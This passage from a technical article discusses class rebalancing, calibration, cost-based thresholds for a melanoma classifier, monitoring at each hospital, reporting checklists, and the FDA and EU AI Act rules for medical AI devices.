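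One of the ten datasets is of little use for judging calibration. About 3% of its patients died of heart disease, yet the supposedly uncorrected model had a calibration intercept of −3.30, as if its training data had already been balanced.

### Do deep networks need rebalancing?

None of these studies tested a deep network on images or signals. The closest is the survey network in the table, which was trained on the answers of 253,680 American adults. Its AUROC was 0.83 without resampling and 0.80 to 0.82 with it. Resampling raised its Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, from 0.098 to between 0.160 and 0.183. Predicting the average risk of 13.9% for everyone would have scored 0.120, which is better than any of the resampled networks.

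Several CXR-LT entries were poorly calibrated, but the results can't show that rebalancing was the cause because the organisers didn't train the same networks without it.

Defenders of rebalancing reply that these risk models had an easier task. In the 2022 simulations, the fitted model had the same form as the equation that generated the data, and a few predefined measurements contained all the relevant information. Logistic regression also has a single best solution, which it reaches whatever the mix of classes. A deep network has to learn its own features, and if most training batches contain no case of a disease, it may never learn the ones needed to recognise it, in which case moving the threshold won't help.

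This argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Most of the gains in the MONICA benchmark were in accuracy on rare classes, and shifting the probabilities can produce such gains on its own. A better test is whether rebalancing improves how well the model ranks patients. Resampling slightly raised mean average precision on MONICA's retinal photographs, which changing the threshold could not have done. No correction clearly helped on its chest films. Kang and colleagues got their best features by training on the natural class proportions.

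Van den Goorbergh's team considered rebalancing followed by recalibration worth the effort only if it improves discrimination, a standard that both sides could accept. Developers should train the network with and without rebalancing, recalibrate both versions on the same checked data, and keep the rebalanced one only if it ranks patients better. Andersen's results include one possible success, in which undersampling raised a random forest's AUROC for low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91, although the area under its precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

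### Choosing a threshold from costs

Once the probabilities are right, the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that dermatologists consider a missed melanoma as bad as 19 unnecessary biopsies. For a patient with melanoma probability p, the expected cost of doing nothing is 19p and the expected cost of a biopsy is 1 − p. The biopsy is the better choice when 19p is larger, which means when p is above 5%. In general,

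threshold = 1 / (1 + cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm)

The table shows the results of applying several rules to 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have melanoma. The classifier is the one from the section on performance measures, with an AUROC of 0.97. Harm is measured in units of one unnecessary biopsy.

| Rule | Melanomas found | Missed | Unnecessary biopsies | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
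| Biopsy nobody | 0 | 200 | 0 | 3,800 |
| Risk above 50% | 81 | 119 | 25 | 2,286 |
| Risk above 5% | 164 | 36 | 484 | 1,168 |
| Risk above 2% | 180 | 20 | 980 | 1,360 |
| Uncorrected score from a balanced network above 5% | 198 | 2 | 4,383 | 4,421 |
| Biopsy everybody | 200 | 0 | 9,800 | 9,800 |

The fifth row shows why probabilities have to be calibrated before a threshold is applied. The clinic applies the right threshold to inflated probabilities, and the result is worse than doing no biopsies. The exact cost ratio matters less, because a threshold of 2% results in a cost only 16% higher than the best threshold does.

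With a threshold of 5%, there are 19 unnecessary biopsies for every melanoma only among patients right at the threshold. Among all patients above it, there are about three for every melanoma.

Weighing the harm of each kind of error also fixes the earlier case of a lesion that logit adjustment classified as a dermatofibroma despite a 25% chance of melanoma. If any melanoma probability above 5% leads to a biopsy, this patient gets one, whichever harmless diagnosis is more likely.

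Patients and doctors may disagree about how harmful a missed diagnosis is compared with a false alarm, which is a good reason to give them the probability as well as the classifier's decision. When tests are scarce, as in the Chagas competition, the number of tests available determines the threshold instead.

### Rechecking at each hospital and over time

Suppose the melanoma classifier moves to a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease. A patient whose predicted risk is 5% now has a true risk of about 22%, so using the old probabilities would leave many patients without a biopsy they need. The prevalence formula can correct this, but it can't correct for different cameras or a different mix of early and late disease. Jidling and colleagues' Chagas network, for instance, had much lower specificity when they applied the same cut-off to a different group of patients.

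Small changes to an image can lower a model's performance. When Dong and colleagues enlarged or shrank their test films by 10%, shifted them by 10%, and added noise to about half of them, the winning entry's mean average precision fell from 0.585 to 0.529.

A hospital should therefore check a sample of its own patients before relying on a classifier, and repeat the check after changes to equipment, referral rules or the software. Between checks, it can track the share of patients the classifier flags, which requires no labels. In the example above, about 6.5% of patients have a risk above 5%. If that share doubles within a month, something has changed. Because doctors usually investigate only flagged patients, the hospital also needs to follow up a random sample of the others to estimate how many cases the classifier misses.

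### What to show a reader or regulator

Readers can learn little from a high sensitivity if they don't know where the labels came from or what the developers did to the probabilities. Reporting the following items lets readers judge a result.

| Item | What to show | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Label source | Who or what labelled the training, validation and test sets | The same software labelled all three |
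| Class counts | Patients and images per class, before any resampling | Only balanced counts |
| Re-reading | How many labels experts checked in each recorded class, and how many were wrong | A single overall error rate |
| Sensitivity | Cases found and total cases for each class, at the threshold in use | Only an average over classes |
| Calibration | Plot, intercept and slope for each important disease, from checked labels and a natural mix of patients | Only an expected calibration error |
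| Corrections | Any resampling, weighting or noise correction, and the data used to recalibrate | Balanced training without recalibration |
| Threshold | The costs behind it and who judged them | 0.5 without explanation |

Two guidelines for medical prediction models cover much of this. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist for authors. Those who corrected for class imbalance should explain why and how, and describe any recalibration afterwards. Readers can use PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, to judge a model's risk of bias, with separate questions about its development and its evaluation.

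### FDA guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The 67-page document covers a device from design through use and gives examples of what to submit (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). It was still a draft in May 2026, according to Chen (2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*), and the FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance.

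FDA's related guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final and covers changes that a manufacturer describes in advance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the manufacturer can later make these changes without a new application for each one. Recalibration for new hospitals seems a natural candidate, but a manufacturer would have to specify the method before approval, and some changes still require a new submission.

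### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets data quality requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data used to train, validate and test a system must be relevant to its purpose and represent the intended patients well enough. The data must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". The Commission's summary on the same page omits that qualifier, which makes the rule sound stricter than it is. Labels count as part of the data, according to a recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

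Article 10 also requires developers to label and clean data suitably, examine them for possible biases, and consider the setting where the system will operate. It sets no maximum noise rate or minimum number of rare cases, so a developer has to argue that the data are good enough for their purpose. An audit by class is the obvious evidence.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, sets 2 August 2028 as the starting date for AI in regulated products (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Devices already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also moved the rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. By August 2027, the Commission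 must specify where existing product law gives equal protection and can replace some of the Act's requirements.

The requirements could change again before they apply. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* describes a separate proposal that would remove medical devices from the Act's high-risk rules unless the Commission later put them back. The question was still open on 30 September 2026, when Germany's association of technical inspection bodies warned against this change in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026).
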